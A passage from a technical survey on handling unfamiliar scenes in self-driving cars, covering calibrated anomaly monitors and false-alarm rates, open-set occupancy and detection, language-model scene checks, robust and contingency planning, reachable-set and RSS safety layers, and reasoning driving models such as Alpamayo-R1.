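and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 drives and α = 1%, τ is the 990th smallest score. If the new drive is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds τ only if it lands in one of the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score.

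It does need exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new scores would not change their joint probability. Frames from one drive violate this condition because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would also be too high, since a camera running at ten frames a second would average 360 false alarms an hour. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot policies, calibrates on whole successful runs instead. Its threshold varies during a run and is set so that at most a share α of new successful runs triggers any alarm.

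The guarantee on false alarms weakens when ordinary driving changes. If engineers calibrate for a false-alarm rate of α, the actual rate can rise as high as α + d, where d is the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any one event. For example, if engineers calibrate for 1% in summer and winter shifts the scores by d = 5%, the bound becomes 6%. Nobody knows d in advance for a season or city that the fleet has not yet driven in.

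Statisticians have methods for tolerating or correcting such shifts. A method by Gibbs and Candès, for example, adjusts the error level of a forecast as conditions change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that these methods repair the forecast's interval, whereas a monitor relies on the exchangeability of its scores. The paper adds that a model that keeps adapting during use can make successive scores more dependent on one another. A vehicle on the road also receives no label to confirm that an alarm was false.

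Calibrating a monitor on ordinary drives does not guarantee a limit on how many hazards it misses. A monitor whose score is unaffected by hay bales can meet a 1% false-alarm limit and still never detect a bale. Guaranteeing a maximum miss rate requires calibrating on examples of the hazard. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrated each monitor on 50 unsafe simulated flights, and the miss rate stayed below the promised limit. Developers can do the same for a known hazard such as a skid, but they have no representative sample of situations that nobody has anticipated.

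### Avoiding an object without naming it

A car does not need to know what a mattress is to drive around it. It needs to know that something solid occupies the lane. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability P that each cell contains something. The usual update adds up evidence as log-odds, L = log(P / (1 − P)). If a sensor reading alone would imply a probability q of an obstacle, and the car started without a view either way, the update is:

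L_new = L_old + log(q / (1 − q))

If a cell starts at P = 50%, three independent lidar returns with q = 70% raise it to about 93%. Free-space estimation uses evidence that cells are empty. A laser beam that travels 40 metres before hitting a wall has passed through empty cells, so the system lowers the probability that they are occupied. Cells behind the wall stay unknown, and a careful planner does not treat unknown cells as free.

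Newer systems use neural networks to fill in hidden areas and assign a class to every cell, or voxel, of a three-dimensional grid. This can bring back the problem the grid was meant to avoid. *LOC* (2025), a paper on open-set occupancy prediction, illustrates how a network trained on a fixed list of classes assigns an unknown object's voxels to a known class or marks them as free. A wrong class may do little harm if the car still avoids the object, but if the voxels are marked as free, the car treats the space as empty.

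In *ProOOD*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) show a case where an existing model kept only a few scattered voxels of a piece of clothing on the road and gave them a low anomaly score. Their method stores an average feature vector for each class and flags voxels that fit their assigned class badly. On 578 images with real anomalies, it raised average precision from about 3% to 8%, allowing a position error of 0.8 metres. Its AUROC was only 62%, slightly below an earlier method's 65%, so the real-world gain was small.

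According to *O3N* (2026), open-vocabulary networks can use descriptions in ordinary language to predict the space occupied by objects from categories they had no labels for. This helps with known but rare objects, such as wheelbarrows, but the vehicle still needs an "unknown" category for objects that nobody thought to describe.

Open-set detection adds a category for objects outside the known classes. The system assigns each lidar point to a known class unless the point's anomaly score exceeds a threshold, in which case it labels the point an outlier. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real roads in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The unknown objects included cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders and shopping carts, some placed by the testers and others encountered by chance. The networks had been trained only on the 19 known classes.

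The best method, LIDO, had an AUROC of 91.7%. But at the threshold that caught 95% of the points on unknown objects, it also flagged 32.7% of the ordinary points. With softmax or energy scores, this false-alarm rate ranged from 47% to nearly 100%, depending on the network. The softmax score had an AUROC of 79% on one network and 26% on another. Because 26% is below 50%, the second network was usually more confident about unknown objects than about ordinary ones.

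The scores added at most 0.25 milliseconds per frame, so computing time was not the obstacle. Adding cameras to the lidar improved some scores and worsened others. These rates count single points in single frames, not vehicle alarms. A system that groups points into objects and follows them over time could discard many stray errors, but Yan and colleagues did not test one.

Even a perfect grid would show only whether space is occupied. A drifting plastic bag occupies cells that a car can drive through, while floodwater can look like a flat, free surface. The planner must also respond to what the grid contains, which PlanT 2.0 often failed to do in *Fail2Drive*.

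### Familiar objects in a strange scene

In one widely shared incident, a Tesla followed a truck carrying traffic lights, and the car's display showed a stream of lights flying towards it. Each detection was correct, but the lights were cargo and weren't controlling traffic. Researchers call such a scene a semantic anomaly, meaning that familiar objects take on a different meaning because of how they are combined. A score based on how unfamiliar the individual objects are is unlikely to flag such a scene.

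In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) tried to detect unfamiliar scenes using the general knowledge a language model learns from text. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into short phrases, such as "traffic light on a truck". The language model, text-davinci-003, then reasoned step by step about whether any of them could confuse a self-driving car. Tests in the CARLA driving simulator included trucks carrying traffic lights, stop signs printed on billboards, and oddities such as an elephant or an aeroplane in the next lane.

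They compared the language model with a Mahalanobis monitor and with SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the object detector is about its output. In a second test, the monitors had to catch the object detector's mistakes in ordinary scenes.

| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms | Detector mistakes caught | False alarms in second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
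| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The language model and SCOD caught almost opposite kinds of error, which is a good reason to run both. The Mahalanobis monitor did worse than random guessing in the second test because it raised alarms more often on correct detections than on mistakes. It did best on the strange objects, at 67%, but Elhafsi and colleagues note that these looked cartoonish, so it may have responded to the graphics.

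The scoring favoured detection because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection, but each observation without an anomaly could add a false alarm. At ordinary traffic lights, the language model raised false alarms in 46% of observations. Most of its errors came from incorrect scene descriptions. When the simulator supplied correct ones, the model detected every anomaly and its overall false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

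A language model is also slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) therefore runs a faster detector first, which compares a numerical summary of the scene with summaries from ordinary drives. The language model is used only if the detector raises an alarm. In early experiments, a version of the detector based on text descriptions did not beat step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4V, a larger model.

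Later monitors use vision-language models, which take the image directly instead of a list of phrases. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 of them on real driving images. When asked only whether a scene was anomalous, the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected 70% of the anomalies and took about 25 seconds per image. The detection rate of another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose from 62% to 90% when the model was asked to describe the street, infrastructure, movable objects and environment separately before answering.

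They then used this procedure to label images, had people correct many of the labels, and trained a much smaller model on the result. The smaller model caught 90.8% of anomalies with 93.8% accuracy and took only 0.08 seconds per image. But the 1,020 test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model detects kinds of anomaly that the collection lacks.

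Compressing a vision-language model to run in a car can weaken its detection. Runwal and colleagues cut one model's time per decision from about 25 seconds to half a second, partly by storing its weights with four bits each. With one four-bit format, the model worked acceptably on still images, but its detection rate fell to 10.6% on video. Developers therefore have to test the compressed model on the kind of input it will receive in the vehicle.

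### When most alarms are false

Brusnicki and colleagues used a test set in which half the images were anomalous. On the road, nearly all driving is ordinary, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. Let b be the share of driving time that is unfamiliar, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(real | alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

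Suppose that one minute of driving in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor checking once a minute raises an alarm in 95% of unfamiliar minutes and 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 minutes, it would raise 95 correct alarms in the 100 unfamiliar minutes and 999 false alarms in the 99,900 familiar ones. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms would be correct.

Most measured rates are worse than these. The detection rate and accuracy of Brusnicki and colleagues' small model imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%. If one image in 1,000 were anomalous, only about 3% of the model's alarms would be real.

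A car that stopped at every alarm in the example would stop about once every 90 minutes, and more than nine in ten of those stops would be unnecessary. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 6,000 unnecessary stops daily. Some would happen on fast roads or in junctions, where a stationary car is a hazard. Semantic anomalies caused the same hazard in simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, where the car stopped in the middle of junctions and on a freeway.

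Frequent fallbacks may not improve a vehicle's success rate. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors on simulated trips with random faults, such as a planner that skips a required checkpoint. A monitor that judged only the current state triggered about 30 fallbacks on average, but the success rate was 44%, the same as with no monitor.

Still, the alarm in the example raises the probability of an unfamiliar situation from 0.1% to about 9%. There are 999 false alarms for every 95 real ones, so acting on an alarm is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 10.5 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. Easing off the accelerator and leaving a larger gap easily meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway probably doesn't. The response should therefore start gently and become stronger only as evidence builds up.

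Engineers can also try to reduce false alarms. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate in the example would have to fall to about 0.1%. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce it from 1% to 0.01% if the errors were independent. Errors are rarely independent, because whatever triggered the first false alarm, such as an odd shadow, is usually still there for the second.

### Predicting bad plans instead of strange scenes

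Many of these alarms would be pointless even if the scene really were new. For example, a car following an unusually coloured bus at a safe distance needs no warning. Critics of novelty scores argue that a monitor should flag only shifts that make the vehicle drive badly. The crashes into ordinary, correctly detected vehicles also support their argument, since a monitor that looks only for strange objects would give no warning before them.

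*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges the scene and the car's action together. For example, a car should drive past a stop sign printed on a billboard but stop for a charged fire hose across its lane. The monitor gives a vision-language model a short video clip that ends before the outcome and prompts it to choose whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares the answer with what the car did.

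On 235 computer-generated clips, this method detected 77.3% of the wrong actions, compared with 53.6% for a model that judged the whole video in one step. False alarms also rose, from 7.2% to 12%. A variant of the method detected 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually the more dangerous errors. The variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, which is too slow to prevent a mistake on the road, though it could help engineers search recordings for mistakes.

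Failure predictors can be much faster. Engineers run the planner on recorded drives, mark the frames where its plan was bad, and train a small network to predict those marks. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) applied this method to VAD, an end-to-end driving model, and counted a plan as a failure if its average distance from the human driver's path was more than 2 metres. A predictor that used only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path had an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 86.8% for one that used VAD's internal features.

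Adding the internal features to the second predictor did not clearly improve it. This may be partly because the researchers defined failure by deviation from the recorded path, and a fast car covers more ground and so can deviate further. To check, they repeated the test with other definitions, including how close the plan came to other road users and whether it crossed the edge of the road. The internal features still brought no measurable improvement.

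Advani and colleagues also directly compared novelty detection with failure prediction, on a network that maps lanes from camera images. Novelty scores based on the network's internal features predicted large map errors better than chance, with an AUROC of 64% to 73%. A predictor trained on examples of such errors did better, reaching 78% with the internal features and 82.5% with only the finished map.

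Checking the planned path directly can also catch some planner failures. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes hazard monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted motion of other road users and hand control to a fallback controller if the two conflict. This check needs no examples of failure, but it depends on correctly detecting other road users and predicting their motion.

Failure predictors only partly address the objection, because they learn from recorded failures and can themselves fail on unfamiliar scenes. Advani and colleagues tested theirs on new drives from the same datasets, where the failures probably resembled those in training. A predictor trained without examples of flooded underpasses may rate a plan to drive through one as safe. A novelty score needs no examples of failure and might still raise an alarm there, which is a reason to run one alongside the failure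 predictor even though novelty scores produce false alarms.

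## Planning when the model may be wrong

Even when an alarm gives engineers reason to distrust the driving network, the moving car still needs a path for the next few seconds. A planner can choose a path that would remain acceptable if some of its models or predictions were wrong. This approach has reduced failures in simulation, sometimes sharply. Engineers can also add a simpler program that blocks any path that breaks a fixed rule. Fixed rules can offer mathematical guarantees, but only under assumptions about perception and other road users that may not hold in an unfamiliar scene.

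### Choosing the path with the best worst score

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced robust imitative planning, an early method for planning a path when driving networks disagree. The method trains an ensemble of K imitation networks, each on its own random resample of the recordings. Each network gives any candidate path a likelihood, which measures how well the path fits what an expert driver would do in the scene. Filos and colleagues also use disagreement between the networks as a warning.

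The planner then chooses the path

y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

where x is the sensor data, y a candidate path and q_k(y | x) the likelihood that network k gives it. For each path, the planner keeps only the lowest of the K scores, and it selects the path whose lowest score is highest. In navigation, it adds a term that rewards paths ending near the goal. Filos and colleagues take the worst-case rule from robust control and trace it to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. They also tested a second rule, which averages the K scores.

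Suppose a car with three networks approaches a grey tarpaulin on the road. Path A drives over it, and path B slows down and goes around it. The networks give A scores of −1, −1 and −9, and all three give B −4. The scores are logarithms of likelihood, so a difference of one means a factor of about 2.7. The first two networks' scores make A about 20 times as likely as B, while the third's make B about 150 times as likely as A.

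The average score is −3.67 for A and −4 for B, so a planner that uses the average drives over the tarpaulin. The worst score is −9 for A and −4 for B, so a planner that uses the worst case goes around it. The third network may well be wrong, but in that case B delays the car by only a few seconds, whereas A could end in a crash if something solid lies underneath.

Averaging logarithms is itself fairly cautious. If the third network's score for A fell below −10, the average would also favour B. If the planner averaged the likelihoods themselves, it would choose A no matter how low that score fell.

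### Results on unfamiliar roads

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of routes in the CARLA simulator. The models learned from recordings of CARLA's autopilot in one town and then drove on hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, none of which appeared in training. A fourth group of routes ran through a busy town. Each route had ten runs with varied starting conditions. The table gives the success rates.

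| Planning rule | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| Best score among networks | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% | 50.9% |
| Average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% | 64.5% |
| Worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% | 62.7% |

The planner in the second row serves as a control. It also had several networks, but it chose the path with the highest score from any one network, and it did worse than a single network on turns and roundabouts. The gains therefore came from how the planners combined the scores, rather than from extra networks alone. Worst-case planning did best on turns and roundabouts and averaging did best elsewhere, but the standard errors were mostly between 5 and 23 percentage points, so the test does not show which is better.

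Even the worst-case planner failed in 58% of the roundabout runs. Caution helps a planner choose among the paths it can evaluate, but it probably cannot compensate when none of the networks was trained on the road layout. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that adapts to new conditions by asking a human driver for help and learning from the answer.

Another model in the test received the simulator's true state instead of sensor data. It succeeded in 65.5% of the busy-town runs, about as many as the robust planners, but in 5% or fewer of the runs in each of the other three groups. As with PlanT 2.0 in *Fail2Drive*, accurate information about the scene did not ensure that the model drove well.

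On real recordings from Boston, worst-case plans averaged 3.29 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 3.64 metres for a single network's plans. This was an open-loop test, and Filos and colleagues could not ensure that the scenes were unfamiliar.

Like an ensemble alarm, the method fails when all the networks are wrong in the same way. If their training data included no drivers stopping at a blocked road, even the lowest score for driving on may be high.

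### When caution keeps a car from moving

A worst-case planner becomes more cautious as its ensemble grows, because an extra network can lower the minimum score but never raise it. Suppose a car with ten networks comes up behind a delivery van with an unusual lift on the back. Nine networks give passing the van a score of −1 and one gives it −9, while all ten give waiting −4. The planner compares the lowest scores, −9 for passing and −4 for waiting, and waits. A fraction of a second later, it repeats the calculation with the same networks and almost the same image, and waits again, so the car could stay there until the van leaves.

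The average score for passing the van is −1.8, so a planner that used the average would pass. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the two rules because it averages only the worst share α of the scores. With α at 20%, passing scores (−9 − 1) / 2 = −5 and the car waits. With α at 30%, passing scores (−9 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −3.67 and the car passes. At the tarpaulin, where one network in three gave driving straight on a low score, a planner that averaged the worst two scores would still go around.

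Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR for cases where one pessimistic model may simply be a poor fit, although their experiments cover only averaging, the worst case and the two simpler rules in the table. They also mention mean-variance planning, which subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is 14.2 for driving over the tarpaulin and zero for going around, so any λ above about 0.023 favours going around.

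Engineers have to set α or λ before the drive. The right value depends on how often a single model is correct when it rates a plan poorly and the others don't, and engineers can measure that only for scenes they have already collected. A tarpaulin with nothing under it and one covering a kerbstone may produce the same scores.

### Keeping more than one continuation open

Cars can also get stuck because of uncertainty about people. A driver in the next lane may let the car merge or may close the gap. If the planner prepares only for the more likely reaction, the car may crash if the other one happens. If the planner instead looks for a single path that is safe in both cases for the next four seconds, it may find none except staying put. But the driver's reaction usually becomes clear within a second or two.

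Contingency planning makes use of this. The planner computes one opening move and several continuations, one for each prediction. The merging car might hold its speed and position for a second, then pull in ahead if the other driver slows down, or brake and go behind if the driver speeds up. Let s be a predicted scenario with probability π_s, J_s the cost of the plan for it, and u_k,s the steering and acceleration command at step k of that plan. The planner solves

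minimise Σ_s π_s J_s, with u_k,i = u_k,j for all scenarios i and j while k ≤ k_b

The constraint makes all the plans identical up to the branching step k_b, because the car has not yet identified which scenario it is in. Each plan must still avoid collisions in its own scenario.

In *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) tested this in 100 simulated merges with three other vehicles, randomly varying the starting positions and driving styles. A neural network supplied the predictions, and each plan covered four seconds.

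| Planner | Merged | Aborted | Collided | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for the likeliest prediction | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.84 m/s |
| One plan for the four likeliest predictions | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.40 m/s |
| Four branches, one per prediction | 92% | 7% | 1% | 7.76 m/s |
| Two branches, with similar predictions merged | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.17 m/s |

The single plan for four predictions avoided all collisions but aborted almost twice as many merges as the plan for one prediction. In a separate junction scene with 12 other road users, the four-prediction plan got stuck at the entrance. The two-branch planner completed the turn, while the planner that used only the most likely prediction crashed.

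Bouzidi and colleagues reduced the number of branches by grouping predictions that leave the car similar room to move. If two predictions leave corridors that largely overlap, the planner keeps only the overlap, which is safe under both predictions. This cut the time per plan to 64 milliseconds, from 233 with four separate branches.

Branching too late can also cause a failure. In the junction scene, the car needed 1.7 seconds to predict with enough confidence what the others would do, but after 0.9 seconds no allowed acceleration or braking would have kept both of its original options possible. The planner therefore replaced the more ambitious option with a slower one that left enough time. A version that did not check whether there was enough time failed to cross the junction safely.

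With only 100 merges, zero collisions is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Their driving varied, but the test included no unusual behaviour such as reversing out of a closed road or stopping to pick up a fallen ladder. The branches cover only behaviour the prediction network can produce.

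### Predicting how others will react

Many contingency planners treat predictions as fixed, although people respond to what the car does. If the car edges towards a gap in traffic, another driver may give way. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) generates the movements of the car and the surrounding traffic together. It samples several short opening segments and discards those that fail checks on safety, traffic rules, comfort and progress. If none passes, the car brakes hard. For each remaining opening, it generates several longer futures and scores the car's candidate plans across all of them.

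*CoPlanner* gives these futures equal weight and averages their costs, to avoid the excessive caution of worst-case planning. But averaging can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one plan has a cost of 50 in one future out of ten and zero in the others. Its average cost is 5, so the planner would prefer it to a plan with a cost of 6 in every future, even if the 50 represents a crash.

Prediction also helped in a larger simulated test. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to drive on a three-lane German motorway. One network estimates where the vehicles ahead will be in one and two seconds. Another estimates how likely a human driver would be to change lanes, and a rule-based model excludes changes into gaps that are too small. The car uses these outputs to choose a lane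 every two seconds and an acceleration every tenth of a second.

In ordinary traffic, the car collided in 0.1% of runs, compared with 0.7% to 2.7% for four other learned methods. Fang and colleagues also ran two tests of how well it generalised. When they raised traffic density by half, the car collided in 0.3% of runs, compared with 1.8% for both of the other methods in that test. When a vehicle 100 to 300 metres ahead braked to a halt and stood still for three seconds, the car collided in 1.0% of runs, compared with 24.8% and 24.1%.

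In tests with parts of the system removed, the collision rate in ordinary traffic was 3.4% without either prediction network or the lane-change rules. Adding the lane-change guidance reduced it to 2.6%, and adding the predicted positions reduced it to 0.1%.

The system samples only one future per decision, so it does not compare several reactions as a contingency planner does. The simulated drivers followed the same two rule-based models that the car used in its predictions and lane-change checks, with settings fitted to recordings of real drivers. This probably made them easier to predict than real people. A driver that used only those rules had no collisions in ordinary traffic, although it averaged 147 km/h instead of 159.

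### Reachable sets and fail-safe paths

All these planners can still choose a dangerous path if their networks are wrong in the same way. A safety layer checks each path before the car follows it, using rules that engineers can analyse without knowing how the network works. If a path fails the check, the layer replaces it, usually with braking.

One kind of check uses reachable sets, which contain every state a vehicle could reach by a given time within stated limits on its speed and acceleration. Bouzidi and colleagues compute these sets for the self-driving car to find its driving corridors. A safety layer can also compute them for other road users to find all the space they might occupy.

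A car moving at 10 metres per second that can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s² will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further on after one second. After two seconds, the range is 6.25 to 26 metres, because the car may have stopped or kept accelerating. A self-driving vehicle whose path avoids the space the car could occupy at each moment cannot collide with it, whatever the car's driver does within those limits.

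The drawback of this guarantee is that the sets grow quickly. At a busy junction, they may cover the whole crossing within a few seconds, and a car programmed to wait for a completely clear path would not move.

In fail-safe planning, a safety layer checks at each step whether the car could follow the new path for one more step and then brake to a stop without entering any space that others might occupy. If it could, the car takes the step and stores that braking path; otherwise, it follows the one it stored earlier. As long as the drive starts with a verified braking path, the car always has one available.

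A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop. If hay bales block the whole road and the learned planner would drive on, the layer lets the car approach, then brakes while at least 16 metres remain. Given the obstacle positions that PlanT 2.0 received in *Fail2Drive*, such a layer would have prevented that model's collisions on blocked roads, assuming the brakes worked as expected.

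Both methods need perception to find every relevant object and to bound the error in its position and speed. A mattress that the system marks as free road has no reachable set, so the layer approves a path through it. Misclassifying an object can also be dangerous if the limits depend on its class. If the layer treats a child on an electric scooter as a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 metres per second, it reserves 4 metres for the next two seconds, but a scooter moving at 7 metres per second covers 14 metres in that time.

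Fail-safe planning also assumes that the tires have enough grip to brake as planned, and it guarantees only that the car can stop without driving into someone. Another vehicle may still hit it from behind, so the fallback must also account for where and when to stop.

A weaker form of this idea considers only predicted behaviour instead of everything physically possible. *CogDrive* (2025) describes a planner that adds a short emergency path designed to stay safe under all the behaviours its network predicts. This leaves the car more room in dense traffic, but the emergency path may fail if someone does something the network did not predict.

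### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, limits the problem by assuming that other road users behave reasonably. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that a car surrounded by other vehicles cannot ensure that none of them hits it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Crashes would be eliminated only if every road user followed the rules.

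Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted to avoid overly defensive driving, which would confuse other drivers and block traffic. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a logical analysis of RSS, the model permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving. The line between the two depends on what a society accepts.

For two cars in the same lane, RSS requires a minimum gap of

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

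or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the car in front. The car behind has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than b_max. The first three terms give the distance that the car behind may cover before it stops, and the last gives the distance that the car in front covers.

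With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap is about 43 metres. If the car behind keeps this distance and responds as required, it will not hit the car in front, even if that car brakes at b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

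The proof holds only if the assumed numbers are correct. If a hay bale falls from a trailer and stops almost at once, it decelerates much harder than 8 m/s². The last term of the formula then nearly disappears and the car behind needs about 68 metres, so a gap of 43 metres is too short. If spilled diesel reduces the car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs about 62 metres even behind an ordinary car. Engineers could choose more cautious numbers, but the car would then leave such large gaps that other drivers would keep pulling into them.

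RSS also takes detected positions and speeds as input. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors with a separate model, which relies on at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. If each subsystem misses one object in 10,000 and the errors are independent, both miss the same object once in 100 million. But the errors may not be independent when an object is unfamiliar. A black tarpaulin over a pile of bricks might look like asphalt to a camera and also reflect too little laser light for the lidar to detect. Later extensions of RSS try to account for such uncertainty in the rules themselves. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites one of these extensions, PURSS.

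*Slow Down, Move Over* also uses its formal model to derive monitors that check whether simulated driving still matches the model's assumptions. In a real car, a similar monitor could detect that the brakes are slowing the car less than the proof requires. Detecting that an object is missing from the input would be much harder.

These layers would not necessarily have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes either. A car can keep a safe distance from every cone and patrol vehicle and still drive in a closed lane if no part of the system recognizes that the cones mark a closure.

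## Models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

Models trained on text and images from outside driving may supply some of the knowledge that safety layers and driving networks lack, such as what a row of cones means. Some developers train one large model to write out its reasoning and then plan a path. Others leave a fast driving model in control and add a slower reasoning model for when something looks wrong. Both designs have improved results in simulation, but the models can respond slowly or produce answers that include objects that are not there. Recent tests also suggest that the written reasoning often has little influence on the path.

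### Why general knowledge might help

A model trained on books, websites and photographs can interpret some scenes that are missing from a fleet's driving recordings. For example, the recordings may not include a film crew laying a fake tram track across a junction. The model's training material includes plenty of film crews, trams and temporary barriers, though never in that combination. The model can connect the camera crane, the people with headsets and the track that ends at the kerb, and conclude that no tram is coming. A driving network trained only on recordings would need a similar example in its training data to reach that conclusion.

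*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip maker NVIDIA, adds that a model reasoning in text can compare possible outcomes before choosing a path, and that engineers can read its reasoning or check it automatically during the drive.

However, recognizing an object does not ensure the right action. SimLingo, for example, had broad pretraining, but its performance still dropped sharply on *Fail2Drive*. Such a model may have learned from text that walls are solid, but that knowledge may never affect its steering if it learned to steer from recordings in which the road ahead is nearly always open.

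### From camera images to a path

A vision-language-action model takes images and text and outputs driving actions, often with written reasoning. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a vision encoder turns each camera image into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process like words. A 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens, each covering a 28-by-28-pixel square. Seven cameras would produce 1,120 tokens for a single moment, so the model also supports an encoder that compresses all seven views into 288.

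These tokens go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world, along with the car's recent motion and any route instruction. Cosmos-Reason then writes its reasoning one token at a time. If x is the input and y_t the t-th token of the reasoning, the probability of the whole text is

p(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

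The model generates each token based on the input and everything it has already written. If it starts by describing a cyclist who is not there, it is more likely to then plan to give way to that cyclist.

A smaller network, the action expert, produces the path. It outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts these 64 pairs of numbers into positions. This rules out some impossible paths, such as one that jumps sideways.

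The action expert generates these numbers by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a plausible plan. In training, NVIDIA mixes the human driver's actions a with noise ε:

a_t = t a + (1 − t) ε

The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the driver's actions a. If the driver braked at 3 m/s², then a = −3, and if the noise is +1, the direction is −4. Ten steps, each one tenth of that direction, take the value from +1 to −3. On the road, the network has to use the scene to estimate the direction. Different starting noise can lead to different plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or waiting behind it.

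While generating the path, the action expert can read the internal results that the language model stored for the whole sequence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes this sequence as including both the camera images and the reasoning. The action expert can therefore plan from the images and make little use of the reasoning.

### Training a model on reasons

Early collections of driving explanations were poor training material. Labellers sometimes advised caution without naming an action, or cited sunny weather or wide roads, which had not influenced the driver. Some had watched the whole video and explained a decision by an event that happened after it.

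NVIDIA built a set of 700,000 video segments with what it calls Chain of Causation labels. Each label records a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and the visible facts that led to it. For sudden events, the labelled moment is usually half a second before the driver reacts. Annotators look for causes only in the two seconds before that moment and watch the later footage only to see what the driver did.

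People checked about a tenth of the labels, and vision-language models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the labels by answering true-or-false questions about each one. Its grades matched those of human graders 92% of the time, and the structured labels scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form ones. A model that grades labels from its own family may miss errors it tends to make, but the comparison with human graders limits this concern.

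The model first learned to output actions, then to imitate the labelled reasoning along with the driver's path. After imitation alone, it could still cite objects that were not there or plan a path that contradicted its written reasoning, and both errors matter in unfamiliar scenes. NVIDIA added a final stage of reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first was a score from 0 to 5, given by a second model, for how closely the reasoning matched the reference. The second was 1 if the path matched the manoeuvre in the text and 0 if it did not. The third covered the path itself and penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. By NVIDIA's own measures, this stage improved the quality of the reasoning by 45% and its consistency with the path by 37%.

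### What reasoning added to Alpamayo

In NVIDIA's open-loop tests, each model proposed six paths, and the score was the average distance between the driver's path and the closest of the six. This scoring is generous because a car on the road has to pick one path without knowing which is closest.

On held-out recordings, a model trained with reasons had an error of 0.794 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.834 metres for the same model trained only on paths. On difficult scenes, training with reasons reduced the error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about 13%. A third version, which learned to name its manoeuvres without giving reasons, had an error of 0.928 metres on those scenes. About half of the gain therefore came from naming the manoeuvre, and the rest came from the reasons.

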